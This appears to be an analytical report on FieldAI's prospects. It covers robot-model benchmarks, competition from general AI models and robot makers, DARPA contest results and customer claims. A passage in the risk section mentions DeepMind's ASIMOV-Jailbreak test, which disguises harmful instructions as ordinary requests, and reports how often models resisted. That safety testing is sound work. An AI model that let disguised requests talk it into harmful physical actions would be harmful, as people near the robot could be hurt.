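Cen distinguishes vision-language-action models from "robotic foundation models", and puts FieldAI in the second group. Cen says developers of vision-language-action models take a model that understands pictures and text, add motor commands and fine-tune it on robot data, while a robotic foundation model learns physics directly from robots' sensors and the outcomes of their past actions. Cen's example of the difference is a robot that recognises a ditch but misjudges whether it can step over it.

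Ai and colleagues use both labels for π0.7, which they trained on data from many real robots. Cen calls Skild's model a robotic foundation model even though much of its training is simulated. FieldAI's researchers calculated artificial lidar readings to train UNRealNet and used GPT-4o in their memory software. Training on real robot data therefore can't distinguish the two groups.

Part of Cen's criticism still holds. π0.7 uses up to four camera views, each reduced to 448 by 448 pixels, and the positions of the robot's joints. It has to infer the depth of a ditch from images, whereas STEP and UNRealNet use laser distance measurements. A buyer would learn more about a model from which sensors it uses and whether it reports its own uncertainty than from its label.

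### Tests with shirts and tabletops

In the most impressive test of π0.7, the model folded a T-shirt with two heavy industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its folding data with small, light arms and none with the heavy ones. Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded a shirt with the heavy arms either. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts and the operators in 80.6%. Operators of the light arms often approach the cloth at an angle, but the model gripped it from above, which suits the larger arms better. The operators would probably have improved with practice, so the result shows that the model matches experts' first attempts.

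In another experiment in the paper, the team tested whether variety matters by training one version of the model without the 20% of robot data that covered the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short tasks the robot had not practised, although both had the same amount of data. This supports the view that varied data produces general skill, and suggests that a company collecting data only from building sites may miss out on that skill.

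Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks were truly new, because such a large collection may contain similar movements. They were also testing their own company's model.

A university team found much weaker performance in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 30 robot models on 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms, including sorting objects and inserting tubes into narrow holes. The team trained the models on the same demonstrations and gave them 50 attempts at each task. The best model finished 8.8% of the tasks, while skilled people controlling the simulated arms finished 76%. On 18 tasks with real robots, the best of ten models, Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.5, finished 12.8%, while people finished all of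 them.

RoboDojo also tested models in unfamiliar scenes. In 12 of the simulated tasks, half the attempts used the standard scene, and half used different backgrounds, lighting and objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. On a scale that gives partial credit up to 100, π0.5's score fell from 20.9 in the standard scene to 5.8 in the unfamiliar ones, a loss of 72%. The score of the model with the best overall results fell from 22.0 to 1.6. Spatial Forcing, a variant of π0.5 that handles three-dimensional space better, kept a slightly larger share of its score, which fits FieldAI's emphasis on geometry.

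These are poor results for software meant to work anywhere, and a building site changes more from week to week than a table does. However, the demonstrations for those tasks showed only the standard scene, and were supplemented by just 100 recordings of simple movements in varied scenes. The test therefore measures how well a model performs after narrow training, which supporters of large models would say is the problem they are trying to solve.

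### General AI models overtake the robot models

Models that were not built for robots had beaten RoboDojo's July scores by November. In September, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, the company's new general model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the result was good after five tries. The RoboDojo team then gave the same model camera images and had it write movement commands, without any training on the tasks. It finished 22.5% of them, more than any robot model on the public leaderboard, according to *梁文锋、闫俊杰、杨植麟，集体盯上机器人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. In November, Anthropic reported 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2.

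Results on real robots have improved too. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a test called Ember-0 in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score more than doubled in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

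| Test | Who controlled the robot | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, simulated | Best robot model, July 2026 | 8.8% |
| RoboDojo, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% (29.8% in Anthropic's comparison) |
| RoboDojo, simulated | Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% |
| RoboDojo, simulated | Skilled people | 76.0% |
| RoboDojo, real robots | π0.5, July 2026 | 12.8% |
| RoboDojo, real robots | Skilled people | 100% |
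| Ember-0, real robots | GPT-6 Astra | 19.6% |
| Ember-0, real robots | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show that test conditions varied, so the gap between Claude and skilled people may be larger or smaller than it looks. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On five tests that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

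This is another example of the bitter lesson, but it also weakens the position of the companies that have been citing it. Physical Intelligence and Skild spent heavily on robot data, and a model trained mostly on other data has now beaten at least the robot models on that leaderboard. OpenAI drew the same conclusion about its own organisation. 虎嗅 reports that it disbanded its separate robotics team in November and moved the basic research into its main research department, having found that GPT-6 Astra could already control robots.

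Speed is the main obstacle to using these models in FieldAI's market. GPT-6 Astra was too slow to control a four-legged robot's walk directly at 50 commands a second, and the run lasted only five seconds, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). It does better when it only outputs where an arm's gripper should go and simpler software works out the joint movements. Even then, it put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

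Choosing a route through a building takes far fewer decisions per second than keeping a robot upright, so general models are more likely to compete with the part of FieldAI's software that plans missions than with the part that handles balance. General models also need a connection to remote servers, which is less of a problem for dedicated robot models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a news tracker, reports that Multiverse Computing shrank one such model, π0.5, by 60% to run on a small robot computer with 8 GB of memory.

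### From a tabletop to a mine

Nearly all of these tests involve handling objects. The arm sits on a table or on a wheeled base that crosses a flat indoor floor, so the robot never has to judge whether the ground will hold its weight.

The best industrial result has the same limits. DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 and tested it with a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot moved metal brackets from bins to containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that it succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the work took. The success rate is far below Agha's target of 99.999%, although a misplaced bracket is much less serious than an accident on a building site.

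Some recent work does involve navigation. DeepMind has shown an earlier reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, steering the four-legged Spot to fetch a snack, according to The Next Web. Nvidia, a FieldAI investor, has adapted its Alpamayo model for robot navigation. AIAIAI.FYI reports that this version uses camera views and a written instruction to predict the next eight points on the robot's path, and that Nvidia says it beat the models it was compared with on four navigation tests. Choosing a path is much closer to what FieldAI sells than folding shirts is. But these are the developers' own reports, and fetching a snack is much easier than navigating a dark tunnel.

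The tabletop research is still relevant to FieldAI because it shows that skills can carry over to a robot with a different body, and that more varied training helps. It doesn't establish that the same methods can learn to recognise rare and dangerous ground, because most recordings of robots contain very little of it.

### The objection about risk

Agha's complaint that developers of such models treat the models' errors as an afterthought applies fairly well to π0.7. Asking the model for a movement without mistakes makes good movements more likely, but the operator still gets no estimate of how likely a mistake is. If a robot is about to cross a plank, there is no obvious way to apply the rule "stop if the chance of a fall is above 1%" in software that produces only the next second of movement.

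The developers' best reply is that a model with broader experience makes fewer mistakes. A model that has learned from millions of varied images may also recognise hazards that FieldAI's risk estimates would miss. Ai and colleagues trained Physical Intelligence's π0.7 on failed attempts as well. Developers can add a separate risk check, as FieldAI does.

DeepMind makes safety part of its pitch. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) lists it with dexterity and reliability among the model's improvements. The company also published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a safety test of hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests. 凤凰网 reports that DeepMind's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The 99.5% score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the robot. More importantly, the test measures whether someone can talk a robot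 into doing harm. FieldAI's customers worry more about a robot that follows a harmless instruction and walks into a trench, so DeepMind's result leaves most of Agha's objection unanswered.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were recruiting researchers to develop models for robots. The evidence for DeepSeek is strong because its job advertisements are public. Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) describes one for a researcher who understands robot control and can improve models using results from simulations or real robots. 虎嗅 writes that some of DeepSeek's advertisements also ask for experience in autonomous navigation, FieldAI's speciality.

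Moonshot's plans are harder to check. 虎嗅 cites a report that Moonshot was approaching candidates through staff referrals, while InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that it was using recruiters and already had a small team. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has advertised a similar job but says the work will be mainly in digital environments for now. All three companies are hiring or doing early research, so they are unlikely to take customers from FieldAI soon.

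They may still weaken FieldAI's position. 虎嗅 expects the most pressure on robotics start-ups that have data and models but no hardware, working sites or customers. FieldAI has sites and customers, and it could use a general model from one of these companies for planning while keeping its own software for rough ground. But robot makers can use general models too. When the Chinese robot maker Unitree listed its shares in August 2026, DeepSeek bought about 141 million yuan's worth and agreed not to sell them for three years. Unitree agreed to prefer DeepSeek as a partner for adapting large models to its robots when competing offers are equal. A manufacturer with such an arrangement has less reason to rely on a company like FieldAI for software.

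## The case for robot makers writing their own software

Unitree and DeepSeek still divide the work, with Unitree building robots and DeepSeek training models. Figure and Tesla do both themselves. Figure's humanoid robots run Helix, a vision-language-action model it developed for them. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, runs software with the same underlying design as the driving system in Tesla's cars. Cen thinks a company that trains models on its own sensors, hardware and working data will probably have an advantage over one whose software is meant to fit many makers' robots. In that case, FieldAI could lose customers to robot makers even if it beat every other independent supplier.

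### What a maker controls

Engineers who design the whole machine can fix a problem wherever it is easiest to fix. For example, when Boston Dynamics staff used a Google model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to have Spot tidy a living room, they had to tell the model in writing that Spot's front cameras are too low to photograph objects on raised surfaces. A company that designs both the robot and its software could move the camera, but an outside supplier has to work around it or attach its own sensors, as FieldAI does.

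The maker also decides how much of the robot other companies can control. Outside developers operate Spot through its application programming interface (API), a set of commands that Boston Dynamics chooses to offer. In the living-room test, the engineers let the Google model send Spot to a location and have it take pictures, identify objects, pick them up and put them down. Boston Dynamics' software handled the walking, navigation and gripping. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a later demonstration that also used Spot's API. A supplier that wanted to change how a robot shifts its weight on loose gravel would need commands that control the leg motors, and the maker could refuse to provide them.

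Makers can also collect data from every robot they run. When 1X's household humanoid, NEO, can't do a chore, an employee takes over remotely, and the company adds the recording to its training data. Tesla trains its simulator on data from millions of cars.

Finally, a maker can lower the price of the machine. Estrada (2026), in *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*, reports that actuators, which move the joints, account for about 70% of the component cost of Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas. Hyundai Mobis, a parts maker in the same group, will supply the actuators at cost. FieldAI can make a robot more useful but has little influence over what it costs.

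### Robots at work in late 2026

This approach has brought Tesla little paid work so far. On the company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Elon Musk said Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it "in a material way". Tesla plans to use the robot in its own plants first, so construction and mining companies would have to wait longer.

Figure has got further. Its Figure 02 robot has worked on BMW's assembly line in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and had moved more than 90,000 parts by October 2026, according to 虎嗅. A single robot could move that many in 1,500 hours at one part a minute, so the total doesn't require a large fleet. Cen writes that the newer Figure 03 is on trial in warehouses and homes. It can climb stairs and cross uneven ground using its own cameras, which brings it a little closer to FieldAI's work.

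Boston Dynamics' Atlas robots are still learning their first job, arranging car parts in the order the assembly line needs them, at a Hyundai centre in Georgia that opened in September. Boston Dynamics committed all its 2026 Atlas deployments to Hyundai and Google DeepMind, and plans to add other customers in early 2027. Hyundai plans to start using the robots across all its manufacturing sites in 2028, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026).

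Spot, an older and less ambitious machine, is better evidence for the integrated approach. Estrada reports that it costs about $100,000 in its basic form and up to $300,000 with added equipment. Customers use it for inspections in chipmaking, food and drink production and public safety. Intel, which also backs FieldAI, is one of the largest customers. In factories, Boston Dynamics' robots make scheduled rounds, and the company's Orbit software analyses the readings. Customers are evidently willing to pay for a maker's own software in places where the layout changes little, unlike building sites.

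Doing everything in-house is also expensive. 虎嗅 puts Boston Dynamics' 2025 loss at about 2.6 billion yuan ($370 million). Hyundai can afford that, but many smaller makers can't, and some of them use outside models. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* that Gemini Robotics 2.5 works with Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid and the two-armed Franka Duo. So outside software is still in demand, but FieldAI has to compete with Google to supply it.

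### When a maker no longer needs a supplier

Cen mainly worries that robot makers will treat outside software as temporary. A maker uses a supplier to get its robots working quickly, collects data as customers use them, and hires people who can train models. Once its own software is good enough, it has little reason to keep paying the supplier.

The more robots a maker deploys, the more reason it has to write its own software. Suppose, using invented prices, that outside software costs $20,000 per robot per year and an in-house software team costs $50 million a year. With 500 robots, the maker would pay $10 million for outside software and should keep its supplier. At 2,500 robots, the two options cost the same. At 25,000, the number of Atlas robots that Huxiu (虎嗅) says Hyundai plans to deploy, outside software would cost $500 million, ten times as much as the team. At any prices, a per-robot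 licence costs more than a team of fixed size once the maker has enough robots.

The same arithmetic partly protects FieldAI in small markets. A maker that expects to sell only a few hundred robots to mines may never recover the cost of developing software for them. FieldAI can spread that cost over mines, building sites and several makers' robots.

Robot makers would also find it harder to drop FieldAI than Skild, which licenses its software to makers that build it into their robots. FieldAI sells directly to the companies that use the robots, so Boston Dynamics can't cancel FieldAI's contracts with them. It could, however, offer those customers its own software for unmapped sites or restrict what outside developers can do with Spot. Cen suggests that FieldAI may later license its software to makers too, which could bring in customers faster but would expose it to the same risk as Skild.

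### Boston Dynamics and its two AI partners

FieldAI's founders worked with Spot long before FieldAI and Boston Dynamics signed a formal agreement. Agha's team used Spots in DARPA's underground contest. By February 2026, FieldAI had been putting Spots on construction sites in Asia, Europe and North America for two years (FieldAI, 2026).

FieldAI and Boston Dynamics announced their partnership on 12 March 2026. They say Spot provides the mobility and FieldAI's models let it explore a site without a map (FieldAI, 2026). The robot records progress, compares it with digital building plans and looks for hazards such as standing water and blocked exits. FieldAI also agreed to deploy more Spots, creating "one of the largest third-party quadruped fleets in the world". The announcement doesn't include the number of robots, an end date, an exclusivity commitment or details of how deeply FieldAI's software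 can control Spot.

Two months earlier, Boston Dynamics (2026) had announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to use Gemini Robotics models in Atlas. Researchers at both companies were to work on industrial tasks, starting with car making. Cen interprets this as a step towards Boston Dynamics having its own software, but the announcement only partly supports that. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, said the company "knew we needed a partner" to develop new vision-language-action models. So after more than 30 years of building robots, Boston Dynamics still wanted outside help with its most ambitious one. However, it chose DeepMind over FieldAI, and joint research could teach its staff to do more of the work themselves.

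At first the agreements barely overlapped, since one covered Spot on building sites and the other covered Atlas in factories. That changed in less than four weeks, when Boston Dynamics moved customers of AIVI-Learning, its tool for analysing Spot's inspection images, to a version based on Google's Gemini models on 8 April. The new version reads gauges, counts pallets and detects puddles, and the company planned to add alerts about unauthorised people. FieldAI's system also reports standing water and other hazards. FieldAI still handled navigation through unmapped sites, but Boston Dynamics and Google were already selling some of the analysis that customers want from the robot's inspections.

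AIVI-Learning customers must share their data with Boston Dynamics, which uses it to improve the models. A robot maker could build up the data Cen has in mind this way, although these customers mostly run factories, not building sites. When Spots run FieldAI's software, FieldAI's models learn from the data, according to the March announcement, which doesn't mention whether Boston Dynamics receives any.

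### Hyundai owns one partner and invests in the other

Hyundai's investment in FieldAI suggests that the group wants both FieldAI and Boston Dynamics to succeed, but its reported stake is too small to give it much reason to protect FieldAI if Boston Dynamics decides to compete with the startup. Costelloe's *Robotics Startup FieldAI Says It Received Investment from Hyundai* reports that FieldAI confirmed a "financial investment" without giving the amount. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Invests in U.S. Robotics Software Firm, Expands Global Partnerships* puts it at several million dollars and quotes a LinkedIn post in which FieldAI described a partnership for construction and industrial sites. At FieldAI's August 2025 valuation, $5 million would have bought about 0.25% of the company.

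Hyundai has far more at stake in Boston Dynamics. In July 2026 it moved to buy the last 9.65% of the company from the Japanese investor SoftBank (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*). Later that month, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) set out its plans for AI in robots and vehicles, naming Nvidia, Waymo and Google DeepMind as partners but not mentioning FieldAI. Hyundai also plans to improve its AI models with data from its factories, vehicles and robots, then deploy the improved models. FieldAI hopes to do the same with data from its customers' sites, but Hyundai can collect data in its own factories. Estrada reports that it has committed to about 50,000 robot deployments at Hyundai and Kia plants.

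Boston Dynamics' new chief executive may push it further towards writing its own software. Rohit Prasad, who took over on 7 October 2026, previously led work on general AI at Amazon. The journalist Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, recalls that Prasad began building AI models inside Amazon after ChatGPT appeared, and guesses that Boston Dynamics will want something similar. But Boston Dynamics itself emphasised his experience of turning technical advances into commercial success, and its partnership with FieldAI helps it sell robots. At the basic price, every 100 Spots sold for FieldAI's fleet would bring in about $10 million, which a loss-making company would be reluctant to give up.

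### Mixed fleets and add-on units

FieldAI counters the integrated makers by arguing that customers want one system for all their robots. A construction company might use a legged robot on stairs, a drone to inspect the outside of a tower and a wheeled machine to carry materials. If each came with its maker's software, staff would have to learn three systems, and the robots might not be able to share a map or divide up a job. FieldAI can attach its unit to each robot and run them together, while Boston Dynamics has little reason to write software for a competitor's drone. The customer also gains some bargaining power because it can change robot suppliers without retraining staff.

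This is a sensible argument, but there is little public evidence of mixed fleets at work. FieldAI's accounts of its construction business in February and March 2026 describe only Spot. If nearly all of a customer's robots come from Boston Dynamics, that company's own software can manage them together too. FieldAI's claim would be more convincing if a customer reported running several makers' robots on one site for months.

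The number of robots that could use FieldAI's unit is also smaller than it may appear. Cen counts the more than 4.3 million industrial robots in the world's factories as a possible market for added software, but calls that total a theoretical ceiling. An arm bolted to a factory floor doesn't need software that finds a route across rough ground.

FieldAI also can't grow faster than robot makers deliver robots. Cen notes that makers buy many of their sensors, processors and actuators from China, and that tariffs have raised their costs. The tariffs sharply raised the American price of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. A maker can redesign a robot around cheaper parts or negotiate with its parts suppliers, while FieldAI has to wait or find another robot. Supporting many types of robot helps if one maker has delays, but much less if all makers are short of the same parts.

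### Bedrock's driverless diggers

Bedrock Robotics, founded in 2024 by former Waymo engineers, shows that builders will pay for software on machines they already have. It fits its system to heavy equipment, starting with excavators. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) reports that excavators with nobody at the controls have done paid work on building sites since mid-August 2026. Bedrock says its customer count has more than doubled since 2025. One customer, the Arizona contractor Haydon, is using the system to move earth at a remote site in Texas and plans to test it on trenches and larger machines.

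But Bedrock has an easier sale to make than FieldAI. A contractor already owns the excavator and pays someone to operate it, so the contractor can compare the system's price directly with wages. Few builders owned a four-legged robot before they considered FieldAI, and Spot adds at least $100,000 to the cost of trying the software. Bedrock's success is therefore good evidence for retrofitting in general, but weaker evidence that customers will buy new robots to run FieldAI's software. Bedrock will also spend part of its new funding on field teams to keep the machines running, so software on other companies' machines can still need plenty of staff.

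For now, Bedrock's machines dig and FieldAI's mostly inspect, but the two companies could compete as each takes on more of the work on a site. Excavators that measure the ground as they dig could record the progress of the earthworks, leaving less for a walking robot to do. FieldAI's founders have experience with car-sized off-road vehicles and could move towards heavier equipment. Nvidia and Temasek have invested in both companies, so they presumably see room for both.

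### Signs of which way makers are moving

The worst news for FieldAI would be Boston Dynamics selling its own software for exploring unmapped building sites. It would be good news if the two companies extended their partnership to mines or energy plants, and the March announcement presents construction as a model for other industries. Outsiders may not notice if the agreement lapses, because the companies published no end date. The first visible sign might be that FieldAI's Spot fleet stops growing.

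Changes to Spot's API could matter as much as the partnership itself. Boston Dynamics could remove commands, charge more for access or require outside developers to hand over their data, as it already requires of AIVI-Learning customers. FieldAI's data would then help train software to replace its own. Wider access to the robot's movements would instead suggest that Boston Dynamics expects to keep relying on outside software.

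The first outside buyers of Atlas, due in early 2027, will provide another clue. If they can choose their own software, FieldAI could compete for the work, but not if Atlas comes only with models from DeepMind and Boston Dynamics. It would also help to know what share of FieldAI's working robots come from companies other than Boston Dynamics. FieldAI could survive losing access to Spot if that share is half, but it would lose most of its fleet if the share is only a tenth.

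## Whether the software works reliably in unfamiliar places

Customers will keep paying for FieldAI's software, whoever makes the robots, only if it works reliably in unfamiliar places. The most controlled evidence comes from DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, where an outside body built the courses, kept them secret and scored the results. FieldAI and its partners supplied almost all of the newer evidence, which comes from customers' building sites.

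### DARPA's underground contest

In each round, teams sent robots into an unfamiliar course to look for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and mock survivors. Teams scored one point for each report that gave the right kind of object and a position within five metres of the true one. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) gave teams 60 minutes to find 40 objects in the deciding run of the final. Each team could submit only 45 reports, so guessing was a poor strategy. Team members could not enter the course to free a stuck robot, and the robots had no internet connection.

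One human supervisor per team could watch the incoming data, send the robots commands, and drive them by remote control, though DARPA expected weak radio links to make remote driving impractical. A team's score therefore reflects the supervisor's work as well as the robots', and does not show how often the supervisor stepped in.

Team CoSTAR, which Agha led, came second in the tunnel round in August 2019. Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* explains that teams had two one-hour runs on each of two courses, and that their best score on each counted. According to the Department of War, CoSTAR found 11 of the 40 objects and the winner, Explorer, found 25.

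Ten teams competed in the urban round in February 2020, in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington state. DARPA (2020) considered the ability to move between levels the key to success. CoSTAR won with 16 of the 40 objects, five more than Explorer. In Caltech's *Team CoSTAR Takes First Place in Underground Robot Competition*, a team member recalls scoring nearly all the points in the last 20 minutes of each run. Cen says CoSTAR coordinated 11 robots in this round, but the results table in *An Addendum to NeBula* lists four robots in each scoring run. The larger number may refer to the team's whole fleet.

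DARPA cancelled the cave round for physical robots because of the pandemic. CoSTAR held its own test in a lava tube, where one robot found all five objects over 400 metres. Because CoSTAR set the test itself, the result is weak evidence of how it would rank against other teams.

The final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, combined tunnels, city structures and caves. CoSTAR scored 13 in the deciding run and came fifth of eight teams, according to DARPA (2021). The top two teams scored 23 each, so each missed 17 of the 40 objects.

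| Round | Objects CoSTAR found | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, August 2019 | 11 of 40 | 2nd |
| Urban, February 2020 | 16 of 40 | 1st |
| Final, first preliminary run | 1 of 20 | 7th |
| Final, second preliminary run | 11 of 20 | 1st |
| Final, deciding run | 13 of 40 | 5th |

CoSTAR mostly blames hardware for its bad runs. In the first preliminary run, the robots explored the course successfully, but a camera fault stopped them from recording objects. In the deciding run, devices in the robots' own locomotion systems, which were separate from the team's navigation equipment, failed. *An Addendum to NeBula* traces both problems to pandemic restrictions, which kept the team away from its laboratory and robots. If that is right, CoSTAR's fifth-place finish is weak evidence against NeBula's methods. But customers need the whole robot to work, and FieldAI still depends on robots that other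 companies build.

The second preliminary run is more informative, because the team considers it the only run of the final in which its robots started as planned. Two Spots kept going to the end. A third fell after 278 metres, a wheeled robot got stuck after 180, and a drone got stuck after 60. Three of the five robots therefore failed within a combined distance of about 1.6 km, or one failure every 550 metres. The Spot that fell had lost its radio link 80 seconds earlier and still had 22 unsent messages about objects. Another Spot walked over to it and relayed ten of them to the base station.

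No other team scored higher in that run, so one failure every 550 metres shows how far the best systems of 2021 were from the reliability that Agha now considers necessary for industry. It doesn't predict the failure rate on a building site, because DARPA had filled the course with obstacles meant to stop robots. *Our Journey*, FieldAI's history of its founders' work, celebrates the urban victory and moves on to the next programme without mentioning the final.

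### Off-road driving in RACER

DARPA tested the founders' work again in RACER, its programme for vehicles driving fast over open country. DARPA supplied the vehicles and sensors, so the teams competed on software. The first teams came from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) describes the first experiment, held in a Californian desert in March and April 2022. The three teams made more than 40 runs of about two miles each and reached just under 20 miles an hour. They struggled most to recognise obstacles at speed and to tell rocks and ditches that could wreck a vehicle from bushes it could drive through.

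FieldAI says the founders' team was the first to complete all eight courses on its initial attempt in 2022, and that it covered several kilometres without human intervention. The first experiment had six courses, so the claim presumably refers to the second, held that September on steeper and more slippery ground. DARPA's account of the second experiment predates the results, and its later accounts of RACER don't break results down by team. Cen repeats the claim, but FieldAI is so far the only source for it.

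The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was the best test of unfamiliar ground. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that the two remaining teams had never driven there or seen sensor data from the area, and got no practice before the official courses. They completed more than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles, over 150 miles in all, with nobody in the vehicles. The vehicles reached 30 miles an hour and did equally well at night. DARPA sets goals for how rarely people should have to intervene, so it evidently counts interventions, but the article doesn't give the count.

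It is hard to know how much of that success to credit to FieldAI. Agha had started the company in January 2023, and *RoadRunner* (2024), a paper on off-road driving from the JPL project, names Curtis Padgett as the JPL team's leader. FieldAI may still have contributed, because DARPA lists a company called Offroad Autonomy among JPL's partners, and The Org's staff directory page *Ali Agha* lists Agha as chief executive of "Field AI / Offroad Autonomy". JPL's team continued the project and set new project records for speed and distance in the fifth experiment in 2024, according to NASA JPL's *JPL RACER completes Experiment 5* (2024).

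By the end of the programme, soldiers were using RACER vehicles for reconnaissance in a training battle. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) names FieldAI as one of the companies that grew out of the work, and quotes the programme's manager as saying that engineers can now retrain a model for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. Off-road software with years of military funding therefore still benefits from retraining for new terrain, whereas FieldAI claims its product needs no retraining for a new site.

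DARPA's experiments up to 2022 tested NeBula and its off-road successor, but customers in 2026 are buying Field Foundation Models. FieldAI has had almost four years to improve on the older software, and its newer neural networks may do better on ordinary ground and worse on ground unlike their training data. The DARPA record is therefore good evidence that the founders can build robots for difficult places, but it can't be used to work out how often the current product fails.

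### Reports from building sites

The most detailed account of the product at work concerns a data centre that DPR Construction was building. FieldAI (2025) reports that, in one phase of the deployment, the robot:

- took more than 45,000 photographs
- walked more than 100 miles
- mapped four floors
- documented 125,000 square feet of roofing
- scanned 500,000 square feet of interiors

FieldAI published these totals itself and did not say how long the phase lasted. For comparison, it offers only a general description of engineers spending hours each day walking a site with a 360-degree camera. It does not report how many hours engineers spent doing this on the project before the robot arrived, or how often the robot fell, failed to finish a walk or needed someone's help.

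The totals show sustained use. At Spot's top speed, walking 100 miles takes 28 hours, and at a quarter of that speed it takes about 112. Much of this walking must have been repetition. If the robot covered a strip three metres wide, one pass over all the roofing and interiors would take about 19 km, so 100 miles (161 km) would be more than eight passes. A building under construction changes between visits, so repeated passes are a fair test of whether the robot can cope with change, but a weaker test of whether it can work somewhere new.

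Justin Schreiner, DPR's senior superintendent on the project, said the system made the team more efficient and took over some of the more mundane tasks. A public statement from a named customer is some evidence, even on the seller's blog. But Schreiner was talking about usefulness, and a robot can be useful and still need regular help.

Boston Dynamics' partnership announcement of March 2026, *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations*, says that Spot with FieldAI's software cuts inspection and documentation time by more than 90% compared with "manual processes". The announcement, which is dated 2025, apparently by mistake, doesn't explain whose hours the companies counted, on how many sites, or whether the saving accounts for the time spent setting up the robot and checking its pictures.

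A robot could save around 90% of the time it takes to photograph a site and still fail on a tenth of its walks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer takes five hours to photograph a site, and that sending a robot takes 20 minutes of staff time, a saving of 93%. If the robot gets stuck on one walk in ten and somebody spends two hours recovering it, that adds an average of 12 minutes per walk, and the saving is still 89%.

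A competitor's figures are similar. Boston Dynamics' *Turner Construction Uses Ground Robots to Cut Inspection Time* credits Spot, running software from the site-mapping company DroneDeploy, with cutting inspection time by more than 95%. A Turner manager quoted by DroneDeploy says each 15-minute mission saves four to five hours of labour. Most of the benefit probably comes from having any robot carry the camera. FieldAI's advantage should appear on sites where other software gets lost, but the 90% figure doesn't separate those sites from the rest.

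Boston Dynamics addresses reliability more directly in a separate case study. It quotes an unnamed project manager at a large builder, who recalls that earlier robots struggled when conditions changed and says the builder now deploys Spot with FieldAI's software daily. Boston Dynamics also claims that the robot completes missions "without frequent resets or manual correction". The word "frequent" suggests that resets and corrections do happen, and a buyer would want to know how often.

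Building Transformations' *Bringing AI to Bear on Autonomous Construction Site Monitoring* describes NASKA, a FieldAI tool that compares laser scans with a building's digital plans. On one project it checked more than 50,000 installed items, found 14 critical clashes in a month and saved over 500 hours of manual work. That saving comes to about 36 seconds per item, so it may be based on an estimate of how long a person would take to check each one. The account doesn't give the number of missed clashes or false alarms.

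### What counts as a mission

Cen reports that Agha, FieldAI's chief executive, spoke in March 2026 of more than several hundred "mission deployments" on three continents. The figure comes without a success rate or a definition of "mission". The word is unlikely to mean a single outing and may mean something closer to a site or a project. A robot that goes out every day makes 365 outings a year, so two years of work for customers on three continents should have produced far more than several hundred. According to Oitzman, FieldAI had already claimed a similar number in August 2025, when it said it had tested and deployed its software across hundreds of industrial environments.

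| Claim | Who reported it | Baseline | Failures or interventions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and areas at DPR's site | FieldAI | Engineers with cameras; no hours given | None |
| Over 90% less inspection time | FieldAI and Boston Dynamics | "Manual processes" | None |
| 500 hours saved checking scans | Building Transformations | Manual checking; method not given | None |
| Several hundred missions | Agha, through Cen | None | None |

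No independent tester produced any of these figures, and the public might not have heard if the robots had failed often. American employers must report deaths and serious injuries at work to the authorities, but there is usually no public record when a robot falls down a stairwell and hurts nobody. For years, California made companies testing self-driving cars on public roads report how often a person had to take over, but those rules never covered robots on private building sites. Outsiders therefore depend on what FieldAI and its customers choose to publish.

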